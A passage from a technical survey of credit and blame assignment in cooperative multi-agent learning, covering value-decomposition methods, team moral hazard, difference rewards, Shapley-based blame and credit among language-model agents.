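| QMIX | not in general | functions in which no agent's ranking of its actions reverses when others change theirs |
| QTRAN | for the agents' own best choices, after adding V | not proved to cover every function that satisfies IGM |
| QPLEX, QFIX | not in general | every function that satisfies IGM |

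#### Tasks that break IGM itself

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that none of these methods can represent exactly. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2 and earn a reward of 1 if their choices differ, so the best pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 1). If both agents value their two actions equally, IGM also makes (1, 1) and (2, 2) best. If either agent values one action more, IGM excludes at least one of the best pairs.

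For QPLEX and QFIX, this is mostly a problem with ties. They could assign a value of 1 to one of the two best action pairs and 0.999 to the other, which satisfies IGM and leads the agents to different actions. A sum does worse because, with uniform data, it assigns ½ to every pair, which gives the agents no basis for choosing between actions.

### What the richer methods gained

Predator-prey games are a harder test of the same difficulty. In Son and colleagues' version, the team earned 1 when at least two predators caught a prey together and lost up to 1.5 when one caught it alone. With small penalties, every method learned to hunt. With four predators and larger penalties, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. One version of QTRAN also failed to earn a positive reward at the largest penalty, while the other was still improving.

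Training may miss the right answer even when a method can represent it. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a joint action a stable point if training that starts from it can lead back to it. QPLEX can have several stable points that are not the best action. Two extensions of QMIX have other faults. In WQMIX, the best action is sometimes not stable, and in ResQ, training can find the best action and then lose it. Wang and colleagues had proved that methods covering all IGM functions converge to the best values, but their proof assumes that each round of training finds a perfect fit and does not cover gradient-based optimization.

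In Tao and colleagues' predator-prey test with eight agents, all the methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty rose to 5, agents trained with existing methods learned to avoid capturing prey and scored about 0, while those trained with the paper's new method, MRVF, kept hunting. MRVF chooses a joint action in rounds. If the first round finds one worth 5, the second learns only how far other joint actions exceed 5, so anything worse counts as zero and no longer deters the agents from a better option. MRVF compares joint values between rounds while the agents are acting, which may require information that separate agents don't have.

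Results look quite different on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which a team of units fights a battle in a video game. Tao and colleagues counted the scenarios where each method came first or last, treating scores within 0.05 as tied. QMIX was among the best in three scenarios and among the worst in one. QPLEX and QTRAN were each among the best in one, but QPLEX was among the worst in three and QTRAN in five. Tao and colleagues explain that a single unit's action in one step has little effect on the battle, so an increasing function fits these tasks well.

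Baisero and colleagues used a newer version, SMACv2, with nine scenarios and five runs of each method per scenario. VDN alone was not competitive, but adding the QFIX correction raised it to about the level of QPLEX or slightly above, with steadier training. The corrected VDN also had a smaller mixing part. For battles between teams of 20 in one group of scenarios, it had 138,000 parameters, compared with 201,000 for QMIX and 882,000 for QPLEX. In the cooking game Overcooked, the best results came from adding the correction to QMIX rather than VDN.

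### Mixing without any constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monotonicity*, accepted at AAAI 2026, that the mixing network may not need any constraint. The three-action game shows the risk of removing it. Suppose both agents value action 1 at 0 and the other actions at 1. An unconstrained network can turn two zeros into 8, a zero and a one into −12, and two ones into 0. It then predicts every payoff perfectly, but both agents choose actions they value at 1, so the team gets 0 instead of 8.

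Under uniform exploration, training is ordinary curve fitting, and this fit is as good as one that satisfies IGM. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee in this case. They claim that nearly greedy exploration changes the outcome, because the agents' values then determine which joint actions they try. The quantity that training reduces is

L = Σ μ(a) · (payoff(a) − Q(a))², summed over all joint actions,

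where μ(a) is the probability of joint action a under the current values.

Their analysis covers a game with a single state, fixed payoffs and one best joint action. It assumes that the network can fit the payoffs exactly, that each agent has a single preferred action and nearly always takes it, and that small changes in the individual values affect the network's output. They then look at how L curves around a perfect fit. If the fit satisfies IGM, L rises when an agent's preference starts to shift, so training returns to the fit. They say that if the fit violates IGM, L falls as an agent moves towards its part of the best joint action, so training moves away from the fit.

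The second claim cannot be right as stated. Every term in L is zero or positive, so L is at its minimum at any perfect fit and cannot fall further. The proof also assumes that an agent can raise the payoff by switching alone to its part of the best joint action. But in the three-action game, a lone switch from a pair worth 0 lowers the payoff to −12. Nearly greedy exploration might still steer training towards IGM before the fit is perfect, but the proof doesn't show this.

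The experiments are more encouraging. In a version of the game that pays 12 instead of 8, the unconstrained network learned all nine payoffs and its agents chose the best pair, while QMIX's agents earned 0. In a second game, the unconstrained network's agents earned the maximum of 12 and QMIX's agents earned 10. QPLEX's agents also chose the best pair in both games, although its estimates for many other pairs were far off.

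Hu and colleagues' full method outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three SMAC maps and on three tasks in Google Research Football, a simulated football game. On two further SMAC maps it had no advantage over QMIX. Besides the constraint, the full method rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states and learns from the actions they actually take next, as Sarsa does. Learning from those actions matters because, until IGM holds, agents choosing separately can't reliably find the best joint action. Removing only the constraint led to very poor results on one of the hard maps. These results support the combination and suggest that the constraint is useful when nothing else replaces it.

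### What a plain sum does well

A sum of per-agent values can misestimate the team's value and still lead to the right actions. Suppose two agents each have two actions, and the team earns 1 only if both choose action 1. With uniform data, the best-fitting sum is ¾ when both choose action 1, ¼ when only one does and −¼ when neither does. All three values are wrong, but both agents still choose action 1. A sum is enough to pick the right actions whenever each agent's average results rank its actions correctly.

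A sum also adds no parameters of its own, however many agents there are. Wang and colleagues prove that if agents explore only a little and learn from their own recent behaviour, VDN has at least one stable set of values that leads to the best policy, though the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach those values. The result agrees with the three-action game, where a team that already cooperates keeps doing so.

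Requiring the agents' values to sum to the team's value also helps in Q-learning, because the team's value in one state is part of the training target for the previous state. If every joint action earns 1, VDN gives each of n agents 1/n. Difference rewards, which compare an agent's action with a default, would give every agent 0. Either set of values ranks the actions correctly, but a total of 0 would lead Q-learning to undervalue earlier states.

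These advantages are weaker when agents learn from a fixed dataset collected earlier. Wang and colleagues construct a two-agent, two-state task in which VDN's values grow without limit when the data are uniformly random and the discount factor is above 0.8. This happens because the errors of one fit enter the targets for the next. When trained on stored data from nine SMAC maps, VDN did poorly, while QPLEX and QTRAN learned well.

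### Learning without dividing the value

A team can also learn without individual values. In MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, each agent chooses actions from its own observations, usually with a shared policy network. A separate central network, used only during training, estimates the team's expected return to help judge how well the team did. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which this approach, with careful tuning, performed surprisingly well against value decomposition on common benchmarks.

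In Fu and colleagues' game of choosing different actions, agents with separate policies can learn to choose differently because a small accidental difference between them grows during training. Agents that share one policy cannot learn this, because if each chooses action 1 with probability α, their choices differ with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most ½. Giving agents individual policies improved on standard MAPPO in many SMAC and football scenarios. Fu and colleagues also mention a later method in which agents update their policies one after another, which in theory guarantees that the team's performance does not get worse.

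Leaving the value whole doesn't solve the three-action game, though. Agents that start by choosing at random have p = ⅓, which is below the threshold of ⅜, the same as for VDN. Action 1 therefore does worse on average than the others, and a policy-gradient method would make it less likely. Both approaches judge an agent's action by its average result with the partner's current behaviour, which is misleading in this game.

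Fu and colleagues say they are not proposing a method for every task. Baisero and colleagues, who work on decomposition, consider it an open question whether decomposition is the best approach.

### Reading individual values as contributions

VDN's values add up to the team's value, so each one might be read as that agent's contribution. One of Sunehag and colleagues' tests seems to support this reading. In the fetching task, the team earned 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a delivery. The training signal didn't include which agent had earned the points, yet each agent's value generally rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries.

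But the sum doesn't determine the level of each agent's values. Adding 100 to all of one agent's values and subtracting 100 from all of another's changes neither the total nor any agent's choice. In Son and colleagues' training run on the three-action game, the first agent's values averaged about −1.4 and the second's about −2.6, although the game treats the two agents identically. Someone who read these averages as contributions would wrongly conclude that the first agent was more useful.

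Differences between one agent's values for different actions are more meaningful. Under VDN, they estimate how much the team's average result changes when that agent acts differently and the others behave as they did in the data. These differences still partly reflect prediction. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN's credit as depending on how well an agent's state and action predict the team's return. An agent that can see a teammate about to score could therefore have a high value without having helped.

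The richer methods remove that meaning too. In the QFIX example, an agent could value the other actions at −96 instead of 3, and smaller weights would keep the team values the same. Baisero and colleagues call the individual terms *utilities* because they only rank actions and don't estimate expected performance. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer paper on QMIX, makes the same point about VDN, where an individual term alone does not estimate any expected return.

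## Blame and incentives in teams

Dividing a team's whole result among its members doesn't necessarily give each member a reason to act well. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied this problem for people who share the proceeds of joint work but can't observe each other's effort.

Suppose two workers produce an output equal to their total effort, and an effort of e costs a worker e²/2. If each gets half the output, an extra unit of effort earns its worker only half a unit, so both stop at an effort of ½. The output is then 1 and the total cost is ¼, a gain of ¾. The gain is largest when each worker's effort is 1, which produces 2 at a total cost of 1, a gain of 1. Each worker would choose this effort if paid the whole output, but the payments would then total 4, twice the output.

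No other way of sharing the output avoids the problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) proves this even for sharing rules with sudden jumps. Near the best effort, working slightly less saves a worker about as much as the team loses in output, so the worker's pay must fall by at least that amount to deter it. Since nobody knows who slacked off, everyone's pay must fall this much, and with n workers total pay must fall about n times as much as output. But if the shares always sum to the output, total pay can fall only as much as output does.

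The conflict disappears if the payments don't always have to sum to the output. Paying each worker the whole output minus 1 gives the right incentive, and the payments sum to 2 when the output is 2. If the output falls to 1.5, each worker gets 0.5 and nobody gets the remaining 0.5. Border's example is a bonus for reaching a target. Each worker could get 0.9 if the output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. Each worker then gains by working if the other does too. But if neither works, neither has a reason to start, because reaching the target alone would cost 2. Holmstrom concludes that someone outside the team has to administer such schemes, which may give firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships.

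Better information can also remove the conflict. Miller (1997) proves that shares that sum to the output can still sustain the best effort if one partner can observe at least one other partner's action and report on it. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that several separate measures of output can be enough. With one kind of effort per worker, its condition requires three measures for a team of two and two for any larger team.

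Unlike Holmstrom's workers, AI agents trained on a shared reward need not have any private cost of effort. An equal share of the team's reward is highest exactly when the whole reward is highest, so an equal split gives every agent the same goal as the team. The conflict between individual and team goals returns if training also penalizes each agent for something, such as the length of its messages. With an equal split, an agent also gets little information about whether its own action helped.

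### Difference rewards

*Difference rewards* give each agent a more specific signal. Let G be the team's result, a the actions of all the agents, and cᵢ a default action for agent i, which can mean doing nothing. The reward of agent i is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by cᵢ).

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relates this approach to work by Wolpert and Tumer from 2001. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so if the agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, its reward changes by exactly as much as the team's result.

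In the two-worker example, each worker's difference reward equals their own effort, so the rewards sum to the output, and they lead both workers to choose the best effort. This doesn't contradict Holmstrom's theorem, because computing the rewards requires knowing each worker's effort. When agents interact, difference rewards usually don't sum to the output, just as removing one part at a time gave totals of 2 for AND and 0 for OR.

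Shapley shares always sum to the team's result, but they can reward an agent for useless work. Suppose agent 1 alone completes a task worth 1. If agent 2 does nothing, the Shapley shares are 1 and 0. If agent 2 repeats agent 1's work, the shares become ½ and ½, although the team's result is still 1. Difference rewards give agent 2 nothing for the duplication, but they reduce agent 1's reward from 1 to 0.

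COMA, which Foerster and others introduced in 2018, is a learned version of this idea. During training, a central network estimates the team's Q-value for any joint action. An agent's credit is the estimate for the action it took minus the average estimate over the actions it might have taken, with the other agents' actions fixed. COMA doesn't need a default action or extra simulations to test the alternatives.

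This kind of credit doesn't solve every coordination problem. In the three-action game from the previous section, the team gets 8 if both agents choose action 1, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. Suppose both agents choose at random and the estimates are exact. An agent's credit for action 1 is 13.3 if its partner also chooses it and −8 if not. The average is −0.9, so training moves the agents away from the best pair. When both agents choose action 1, their credits sum to 26.7, more than three times the team's reward.

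### Why blame can rise when an agent improves

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide a loss instead of a reward. The loss is the return the team could have earned with the best policies minus the return it earned. They turn this into a coalition game in which a group's value is how much of the loss it could have avoided by changing its own policies while the others kept theirs. Of the four properties they ask for, three are Shapley axioms applied to blame: efficiency, symmetry and *invariance*, their name for the null-player axiom. The fourth, *performance monotonicity*, requires that an agent's blame not rise if it switches to a policy that is at least as good for the team, given what the others do.

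They prove that no method can have all four. The proof uses two agents with three actions each and these team rewards:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both agents choose action 0, the loss is 2. Either could have recovered all of it by choosing action 2, so symmetry and efficiency give each a blame of 1. If agent 1 switches to action 1, the team's reward rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1.1. But the reward is now 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, so invariance gives agent 2 no blame and agent 1 must take all 1.1. Agent 1's blame therefore rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its switch helped the team.

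The same game shows that giving up symmetry wouldn't help. By the same reasoning, agent 2 would get a blame of 1.1 if it switched instead. Performance monotonicity therefore requires each agent's blame to be at least 1.1 when both choose 0, so their total would be at least 2.2, more than the loss.

Giving up invariance helps. An equal split satisfies the other three properties and lowers agent 1's blame from 1 to 0.55 when it switches, but agent 2 also gets 0.55 for a loss it could not have prevented. Giving up efficiency also works. A method that blames each agent for the loss it could have recovered alone gives each agent 2 at first, for a total of twice the loss. After agent 1 switches, agents 1 and 2 get 1.1 and 0, respectively.

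Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called *average participation*. For every group of agents, it takes the loss that the group could have recovered and divides it equally among those members who make a difference to at least one group. It then averages the results over all non-empty groups. In the example, each agent gets 1 at first. After the switch, agent 1 gets 0.73 and agent 2 gets 0, which leaves 0.37 of the loss unassigned. The total blame never exceeds the loss. The method guarantees only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when the switch doesn't change which agents can make a difference.

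### How much of the loss each method assigns

To compare the methods, Triantafyllou and colleagues used four agents who all fail to act when at least m of them need to. The agents in the experiment have different weights, but the pattern is easier to see if they are interchangeable. The total blame, as a share of the loss, is then:

| Method | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
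| What each agent could recover alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average participation | 15/15 | 11/15 | 5/15 | 1/15 |

When any one agent could have prevented the loss, the first method assigns the whole loss to every agent. When two were needed, it assigns no blame, because no agent could have prevented the loss alone. The Shapley value assigns each agent a quarter of the loss in all four cases. With the experiment's weights, the Banzhaf total for m = 2 is 1.25 instead of 1.5, still more than the loss.

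A second test examined the incentives these methods create. Two agents shared control of one figure in a grid with dangerous squares. The first chose the figure's moves, and the second could override them for a small penalty. The second agent planned its interventions using a model of the first, and the team did best when that model was correct. Average participation and the method based on each agent alone gave the second agent the least blame when its model was correct. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the second agent could have reduced its blame by using a wrong model.

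#### Blame under uncertainty

An investigator may have only an estimate of how each agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that applying the Shapley value to such an estimate typically blamed an agent too much, and that the error grew with the uncertainty. Another version gives each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. It never blames an agent too much, but the total blame it assigns falls as the uncertainty grows.

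They report that methods that assign more total blame tend to be less robust to uncertainty. The Shapley value, for example, assigned more blame than average participation and deviated more from its correct answer. But the method based on each agent alone was one of the two least robust, and both of those methods assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was fairly small.

Assigning too little blame also weakens the penalty for bad behaviour. If all four agents were needed to prevent a loss of 15, fines based on average participation would total only 1, or ¼ per agent. An agent that saved more than ¼ by doing nothing would still be better off. Multiplying every fine by 15 would recover the loss in this case, but the fines would total 15 times the loss if any one agent could have prevented it.

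All these methods judge agents by outcomes alone. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, one driver runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the resulting crash, while a second driver could have avoided it by speeding. Outcome-based blame falls more heavily on the second driver, who obeyed the law.

### Credit among language-model agents

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which a Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem and a Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the Solver's result when it answers alone. Li and colleagues prove that this subtraction doesn't change the average direction of training, provided the solo result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can reduce noise, but only if the solo result is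 a good enough baseline.

This credit gave higher accuracy than giving both agents the same reward in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models. On the main test, MATH500, the gains were 1 to 2.2 percentage points. On one smaller test, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.5% for one model but fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. The method also used more computation than the shared reward.

A related method, SHARP, trains a planner and the workers it gives subtasks to. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP's credits as based on the Shapley value, but a worker's credit is a leave-one-out score, so the credits need not sum to the result. SHARP scored 32.6 on average over four benchmarks, against 30.8 for the best method without such credits. After training, about 13% of the workers had positive credit and 4% had negative. The rest may have been useless or may have duplicated each other's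 work, because leave-one-out scores don't distinguish these cases.

#### Replacing a message instead of removing an agent

Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of having it there, not the value of what it wrote. An agent that normally receives a plan may do badly when it gets a blank one, which would make even a poor plan look valuable. Their method, C3, returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes other messages the agent might have written, and runs the remaining agents to the end each time. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the alternatives. The method works when the record of the run contains everything that can affect the later agents.

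If the estimates were exact and chance affected only the choice of messages, C3's credits would sum to the final reward minus the expected reward for the task, like the advantages of the steps in a single model's answer. Each agent also gets more credit for a message that improves the team's chances. The blame theorem doesn't rule this out, because C3 measures credit relative to the team's usual result, not its best possible one.

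On a two-agent team, C3's ranking of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a more precise reference, compared with 0.29 for a learned network like the one in COMA. Accuracy on MATH500 was 8.3 percentage points higher after training with C3 than with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score.

#### Shapley credits with a fixed total

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose giving agents Shapley credits that sum to the team's score, then dividing each agent's credit among its messages. They present no experiments. They argue that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit. This is wrong when either agent alone would be enough, because each then gets half. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which applies the Shapley value to several answers sampled from one model, correctly notes that answers following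 the same line of reasoning share its credit equally.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also proposes Shapley credits, here to train agents that share one policy. Other rules can assign far more total credit. If three agents earn a team score of 0.25, giving each the full score assigns 0.75 in total, while Shapley credits sum to 0.25.

Agents' behaviour also depends on what the score measures, however the team divides it. He et al. consider agents that pool their findings into one list. If the score is the share of true findings that the list includes, adding any claim that might be true raises the expected score. If the score is F1, which also penalizes false claims, adding a claim helps only when its probability of being true is more than half the current score.

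*Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley values to redistribute rewards among self-interested agents, so that each one benefits from cooperating. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to weight agents' advice on investments. Because the system can't bet against an asset, it replaces negative values with zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. Values of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, for example, become weights of ⅔, ⅓ and 0. These weights don't sum to the team's result of 0.5, and they don't show that the third agent lowered it.

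#### Comparisons of credit rules

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares equal shares, difference rewards and approximate Shapley shares in a team of agents that diagnoses rare diseases. The method uses these credits to select useful passages from past discussions for the agents to consult later, and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Its formula for sharing the team's score scales the agents' contributions at each turn to sum to 1, so the comparison tests how to divide a fixed total, not whether the total should be fixed.

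*SAVOIR* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of a fixed total, although it divides credit among the utterances in a conversation instead of among agents. Rewarding each utterance for its value on its own improved the model's success at social goals by 3.1% over the baseline. Applying the Shapley value to the same kind of estimate improved it by 7.5%. The Shapley version fixes the total but also accounts for how utterances work together, and either change could explain the larger gain. Rescaling the stand-alone values to the same total would help separate the two effects.

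### Finding the agent at fault

When a team of language models fails, developers often want to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 such systems and had people mark the agent and the step responsible for each one. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. These tests used older models, such as OpenAI's o1.

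Giving one agent all the blame ensures that the blame always sums to the whole, but the choice of agent depends on the definition of fault. *DCFA* (2026) assigns fault to the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) assigns it to the earliest step after which failure was inevitable.

Suppose a planner chooses the wrong file, and a checker misses the mistake at the last chance to catch it. Correcting the planner's choice would have prevented the failure, so the planner is to blame under the first definition. Failure became inevitable only when the checker missed the mistake, so the checker is to blame under the second. Either agent could have saved the run, and the Shapley value would give each half the blame. A developer who fixed only the planner would leave the checker just as likely to miss the next mistake.

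Later agents may try to repair an earlier error, which complicates training on such labels. Yang and colleagues point out that treating every message after the first error as bad would penalize those attempts. They propose counting the first error against the agent that made it and rewarding later messages that try to correct it.
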